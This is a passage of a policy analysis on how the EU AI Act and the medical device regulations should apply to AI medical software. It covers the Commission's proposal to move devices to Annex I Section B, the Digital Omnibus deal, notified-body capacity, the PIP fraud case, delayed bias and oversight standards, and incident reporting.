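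A study's overall result can hide poor performance in one group of patients unless the manufacturer also reports results for each group. Suppose skin cancer software finds 90% of cancers on lighter skin but only 60% on darker skin. If 5% of the cancers in the study are on darker skin, the software finds 88.5% overall, close to its result on lighter skin alone. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for this kind of problem in the data before anyone calculates the average.

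### The case for keeping the AI Act

The patient-safety group Health Action International wants the AI Act to keep applying directly to medical devices. So do the TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, and TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. Both associations have a commercial interest, because their members sell assessments and, although they would keep their MDR work either way, the AI Act gives them more to assess.

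The best evidence for having two laws comes from officials, who don't make money from assessments. Flora Giorgio, a Commission official, has said that the MDR does not currently cover human oversight, data integrity and bias. MDCG also writes that the MDR and IVDR "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The word "explicitly" leaves room for the manufacturers' reply that clinical evaluation catches some of these risks anyway. But a manufacturer could much more easily defend refusing to provide automatic logs, or to examine its training data for discrimination, if the only law it had to satisfy mentioned neither.

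Another reason to keep the AI Act is the duties it places on hospitals as deployers, which have little counterpart in the MDR. These duties matter when software works well in the manufacturer's study but less well with one hospital's older scanners, because the hospital's staff may be the only people who can notice.

### What moving devices to Section B would change

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to the devices they cover. Section B contains laws on products such as aircraft, cars and trains, and hardly any of the high-risk rules apply directly to those products. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law.

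In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B as part of COM(2025) 1023, its proposal to simplify the device rules. According to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), the whole proposal aims to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, describes the change as removing devices from the AI Act's high-risk category. Devices would technically still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) covers both sections, but most of the duties attached to that category would no longer apply to them.

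| | Section A (current law) | Section B (Commission's proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| AI requirements in Arts. 8–15 | Apply directly | Commission takes them into account in later rules |
| Hospitals' duties as deployers | Art. 26 applies | Art. 26 does not apply |
| Reports of rights breaches | Required by Art. 73 | Not required by the AI Act |
| If the Commission writes no further rules | AI Act requirements apply in full | Only the existing device rules apply |

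MedTech Europe maintains that the move would apply oversight and safety checks coherently within the device rules, without reducing them. Whether that proves true depends on what the Commission writes afterwards. For this reason, Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, objects to leaving the AI rules to later Commission acts. Parliament can amend a proposed law line by line, but it can only reject a delegated act, which supplements a law. It has even less say over implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law.

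A single law could protect patients as well as two if Parliament and the Council first wrote the missing duties on data, oversight and logs into the MDR. Clinical evaluation and the AI requirements would then reinforce each other in one text, and manufacturers would have one set of definitions. The Commission's proposal would instead move devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements first and leave those duties until later.

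### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, a month before its proposal on devices. The omnibus was meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay its high-risk rules, because the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. During the negotiations, MedTech Europe campaigned for a sectoral approach, in which the MDR and IVDR would contain the AI requirements for devices.

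Parliament agreed, and its negotiating position of March 2026 would have moved devices to Section B. MedTech Europe welcomed this and argued that Parliament had not weakened the requirements for devices. It also warned that the original high-risk rules would take effect on 2 August 2026 if lawmakers failed to adopt the omnibus in time. That date applied to hiring software and the other systems in Annex III, but the rules for medical devices were not due until August 2027.

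Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 that moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the compromise as reaffirming that the AI Act applies across sectors. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 already has provisions on machine-learning systems that change their own behaviour, while the MDR, which dates from 2017, does not mention AI.

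The high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, which gives manufacturers a year more than planned. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a condition being met, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Companies therefore know when the rules will begin, but the standards may not be ready by then.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI component now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Components that solely assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient do not count. In a glucose monitor, an AI alarm for dangerously low blood sugar would still be a safety component, while a feature that predicts when the battery will run out would not. The change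 makes little difference to software such as the chest-scan program, which is itself a medical device and can be high-risk without being a safety component.

Lawmakers compromised on duplicate duties. The Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements for products in Section A by delegated act, but only where the product law gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. It must specify which products and requirements are affected, and must not reduce the level of protection. Risk management and quality management are plausible candidates for medical devices, because the MDR already has detailed rules on both. The duty to look for discrimination in training data would be harder to remove, since the MDR has no equivalent.

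This power also relies on later Commission acts, so part of Wölken's objection could apply to it. But under this power the AI Act's requirements stay in force unless the Commission acts, whereas under Section B they would not apply to devices until it did. A manufacturer that finds a requirement redundant therefore has to keep complying until the Commission grants relief, and patients keep the protection in the meantime.

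The omnibus also includes an 18-month arrangement for existing notified bodies, which matters because manufacturers need assessors who can check a device against both laws. Providers could already process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and the omnibus extends this permission to deployers, including hospitals. A hospital may now use data on patients' ethnicity to check whether its cancer software works equally well across ethnic groups, if this is strictly necessary and the hospital follows the Act's safeguards.

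### The reform of the device rules

The omnibus did not settle the dispute, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR was still before Parliament and the Council. Donawa, a regulatory consultancy, reported after the May deal that MedTech Europe would press for the sectoral approach through that revision. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU institutions, had welcomed the proposal as a whole in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

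In its September 2026 statement *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, TÜV-Verband warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which the whole medical device sector would leave the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. It suggested that calling for AI tests while deleting the rules on AI was inconsistent.

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Reactions suggest that it also kept some relief from the AI Act. In *MDR-Reform*, Dorothee Brakmann, managing director of the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland, praised important improvements in how the device rules work with the AI Act. TÜV-Verband warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

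The committee probably endorsed the move to Section B or something close to it, since neither reaction would make much sense if it had left devices fully under the AI Act. That would match Parliament's position in March, which Parliament gave up in the May deal. The committee's vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text. Until they do, manufacturers have to prepare for the AI Act's August 2028 requirements without knowing whether those will still apply to them directly.

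## What the record of device regulation shows

Both disputes are partly about facts. The product model depends on enough assessors who catch dangerous products, standards that companies can follow, and incident reports that reveal failures. The fullest account of how the device rules have performed is the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), which covers 2017 to 2024. The Commission published it with its proposal to simplify those rules, and most devices on the market in those years still dated from the older directives, so the evaluation is a better guide to the MDR's costs than to its effect on safety.

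### What outside assessors catch

Much of the MDR's strictness is a response to fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for several years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality system, but it was the French authorities who established the fraud in 2010.

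Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, while every German court that had ruled on the question found it not liable.

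The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under the old directive, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. A notified body could therefore do everything the directive routinely required and still miss a fraud like PIP's. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation from them.

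The MDR closed much of this gap. Under Annex IX, a notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. Article 10 requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for claims over defective devices. Joint teams of national and Commission experts now examine each notified body before a member state designates it.

PIP sold something other than what the notified body had approved, and software makes this easier. A company could submit one version of a hiring model for assessment and sell another a month later, without changing a supplier or a production line. Unannounced visits could catch this, but the AI Act leaves most Annex III systems to self-assessment, so no outside assessor visits.

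Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe in this period, but for a different reason. The Commission traces such cases partly to manufacturers collecting too little clinical data, a problem that factory inspections would not have fixed. The MDR requires stronger clinical evidence, and the Commission reports that there has been no major safety crisis since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the MDR works, because PIP's fraud also went unnoticed for years.

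In a survey for the evaluation, 71% of the notified bodies that responded said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. An incomplete report does not mean that the device is dangerous, and notified bodies have an interest in showing that companies need them. Still, these manufacturers knew that an outsider would read their reports, while a provider that assesses its own hiring software has no such reader.

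The number of refusals is a limited measure of safety. By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3%. In the Commission's analysis of 1,149 refusals, 55% occurred because the product lay outside the notified body's designation, and another 16% because the application was incomplete. Neither the total nor this breakdown measures how many unsafe devices assessors kept off the market or made manufacturers improve.

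The best public evidence on AI devices comes from radiology. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for published studies of 100 CE-marked AI products and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. Their search ended in May 2020, a year before the MDR applied, so the result reflects the old directives.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) examined 173 products from 90 companies. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share rose from 39% to 81%.

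Most papers measured technical performance or how accurately the software worked on its own. About a quarter examined whether the software changed radiologists' diagnoses, patients' treatment or health, or costs, about the same share as in the first review. Only 31% of products had any study of this kind. Of the 421 papers added since the first review, 45% were independent of the vendor and 34% used scans from more than one make of scanner, so most of the published research would not show that a program works less well on another hospital's equipment.

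These figures do not show that notified bodies approved products without evidence. The public cannot see the clinical evidence that manufacturers submit under the MDR, and a company may have good studies it never published. Most of the 173 products also entered the market before the MDR applied. The review ended too early to include MASAI and PRAIM, two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening.

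The uncertainty affects the manufacturers' argument that clinical evaluation already catches harmful bias. Outsiders could check that claim if manufacturers published their evaluations with results for each group of patients. Running externally assessed and self-assessed products on the same independent set of scans and comparing their errors would test outside assessment more directly.

### Capacity, cost and delay

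A shortage of notified bodies can keep good products from patients, as it did in the MDR's first years. Designating a notified body took 1,041 days on average, although the latest successful applicants needed only 745. Lawmakers repeatedly extended the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) has tracked the workload for the Commission. All 52 notified bodies under the MDR took part in its latest survey. The totals below run from each body's designation:

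| Up to | MDR applications | MDR certificates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the two columns does not equal the number of applications still pending, because applications include requests to change existing certificates and applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. The slight fall at the end happened because a few notified bodies changed how they count.

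The shortage has since eased. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that members of the association of notified bodies had issued 9,683 certificates by the end of 2024, about twice the figure a year earlier, and 13,953 by the end of 2025. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies reduced their staff as the workload fell. They may therefore have capacity for AI assessments, but not necessarily the right people, since software experts were among the staff they had to recruit for the MDR.

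Certification is still slow. The Commission found that it usually takes 13 to 24 months when a notified body assesses both the quality system and the product, and that manufacturers and assessors each account for about half of that time. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of 2025 survey data, attributes 58% of the time to manufacturers.

Manufacturers can blame these delays on excessive requirements, while defenders of the rules can blame poor applications and understaffed assessors. The even split of the time does not by itself support either explanation, because a manufacturer may spend months answering an essential question or a pointless one. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to know what assessors asked for at each stage and whether the answers changed the device, its instructions or its permitted use.

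The Commission has meanwhile tried to speed up assessments by notified bodies. Its December 2025 draft, described in IPN's *EU draft rules on Annex VII*, set time limits for their work and rules for pausing those limits. Team-NB supported the aim but warned of unintended effects on quality, capacity and cost. The Commission later adopted new rules for notified bodies in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977.

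The evaluation's figures on cost separate what notified bodies charge from what manufacturers spend in total, including staff, documentation and clinical data:

| Average cost of a certificate under the MDR | Manufacturer's total | Notified body's fees |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system, first certificate | €642,000 | €43,000 |
| Quality system, latest certificate | €883,000 | €49,000 |
| Product, first certificate | €617,000 | €76,000 |
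| Product, latest certificate | €386,000 | €68,000 |

On these figures, fees make up between 6% and 18% of the total. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different surveys, and between 14 and 56 manufacturers supplied each figure in the first column. It also leaves out the income a company loses while it waits. But if the proportions are even roughly right, most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting the work, and much of it would remain if companies assessed themselves. This supports removing duplicate paperwork between the MDR and the AI Act more than it supports removing the assessor.

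Critics of the MDR also blame it for driving products off the market. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices (those for rare conditions) to the new rules, and 29% planned to move none. In the Commission's evidence, almost 60% of health professionals had faced device shortages in the previous three years. However, since January 2025 manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device whose absence could harm patients, and they had sent only about 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation. About a third concerned devices with no alternative.

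The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate the MDR's effect on availability. Nobody had a reliable count of the devices on sale before or after the regulation, and supply problems and falling demand also remove products from the market. The same difficulty arises with AI products for radiology. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new ones in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They think the MDR and a saturated market both contributed to the fall, but the counts alone cannot show how much each contributed.

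The AI Act risks repeating the MDR's slow start because of national delays, which the recitals of the Digital Omnibus acknowledge. If a new notified body applied in December 2026 and its application took 745 days, it would be ready in December 2028, four months after the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices.

Existing notified bodies have a head start, but under the MDR they have had to repeat the whole designation procedure to add new kinds of device. Authorities had completed only three of nine such requests by the time of the evaluation. Governments that want outside checks on AI therefore need to designate and staff the assessors well before the rules apply.

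### Standards for bias and oversight

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so providers that follow it now benefit from a presumption of conformity.

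Quality management is easier to standardize, because a standard can require a company to assign responsibilities and keep records without specifying how well its software must treat different groups. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, still listed the standards on bias, datasets, human oversight, risk management, logging, transparency and cybersecurity as under development in July 2026.

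All the standards the Commission requested are late. It made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline on the Council's website. In October 2025, the standards bodies took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that does well in its public enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but the committee might not address an objection to how a standard measures bias until companies are already using the standard.

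The AI Act's wording causes some of the difficulty. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who leads the working group on data, asks how anyone can standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The Act uses that phrase in its rules on when a provider may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. An engineer can measure an error rate, but whether a company needed patients' ethnic data depends on what else it could have used and how much accuracy it would have lost by doing so.

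The draft standard on bias shows one way to avoid such questions. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the standard's scope as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. This makes the standard usable for many products. But if a recruitment company's specification mentioned only sex, the standard might do little about bias against older applicants unless another part of it, or the AI Act itself, required a test. Companies would then make some of the value judgements that critics fear private committees will make.

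Standards for logging and cybersecurity are also late, though they involve fewer moral choices, so the delay alone does not prove that bias and oversight are impossible to standardise. Oversight may be fairly easy to test. A standard could specify how developers should insert false results into the output of cancer software and count how many of them radiologists correct. The critics will have been too pessimistic about bias if independent assessors who apply the finished standard to the same hiring software reach the same verdict, and that verdict agrees with equality law.

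Device regulation has operated with incomplete standards. In October 2025, eight years after its adoption, the MDR had 36 harmonised standards. Authorities filled gaps with more than 100 guidance documents on the two device laws, though only about 40% of respondents to the Commission's consultation thought the guidance brought legal clarity. Where a standard is missing, a notified body can still judge whether a manufacturer's own method is good enough. Most providers under Annex III will have no assessor to do this, so they need standards more than device manufacturers did.

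### Incident reports and software failures

Manufacturers sent authorities over 20% more serious incident reports in 2024 than in 2022. Reports of corrective action, such as recalls and software fixes, rose by only about 1%. The Commission sees the increase in incident reports as a sign that the system has become better at detecting risks, but admits that it cannot tell whether devices became more dangerous or companies reported more. Only 15% of the manufacturers in its consultation said they were submitting more reports than under the directives. A quarter said some of their reports had turned out not to meet the reporting criteria.

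These totals cover all devices, so they do not show how often AI fails. Software failures may also be harder to notice than mechanical ones. A doctor can examine a broken pacemaker lead, but when cancer-detection software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and a later diagnosis may look like an ordinary delay. An incident report then requires someone to go back to the old scan, find out what the software marked, suspect the software and know where to report it. Only 47% of health professionals in the consultation said they knew where to report.

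The AI Act's automatic logs would help with the first steps, which is a practical reason to keep the logging requirement for medical devices, whichever law contains it. Logs would help less with detecting bias, because a single missed cancer doesn't show whether the software misses more cancers in one ethnic group. A hospital would have to compare results across many patients to find out.

The Commission reports that authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples as before the MDR applied, while the number of on-site inspections has stayed the same. Sampling works well for implants, which an inspector can take to a laboratory. To test diagnostic software in the same way, an authority would need people able to run it on scans that have confirmed diagnoses and that the developer had never used.

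The public can see little of this. Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, was supposed to be fully working between 2022 and 2024. Instead, companies could use its first three modules voluntarily. The Commission scheduled those three and a fourth, on market surveillance, to become compulsory on 28 May 2026, with the module for incident reports to follow later.

Voluntary registration left gaps in Eudamed. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of 14 class IIb AI products for medical imaging, found no entry for several of them, including a prostate program from Siemens Healthineers and a tuberculosis detector from Delft Imaging Systems. A missing entry did not make a product illegal, but it meant hospitals had one less way to check what they were buying.

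Once the incident module is working, researchers could count reports about AI devices and see which led to a correction. They would also need to know how many scans each version had processed, since ten reports about a program that has read a thousand scans indicate a higher rate of reported problems than ten about one that has read a million. They would still miss the failures that nobody recognised. To estimate those, hospitals could take a random sample of old scans, have specialists reread them without seeing the software's marks, and check how many of the software's errors had been reported to the authorities.
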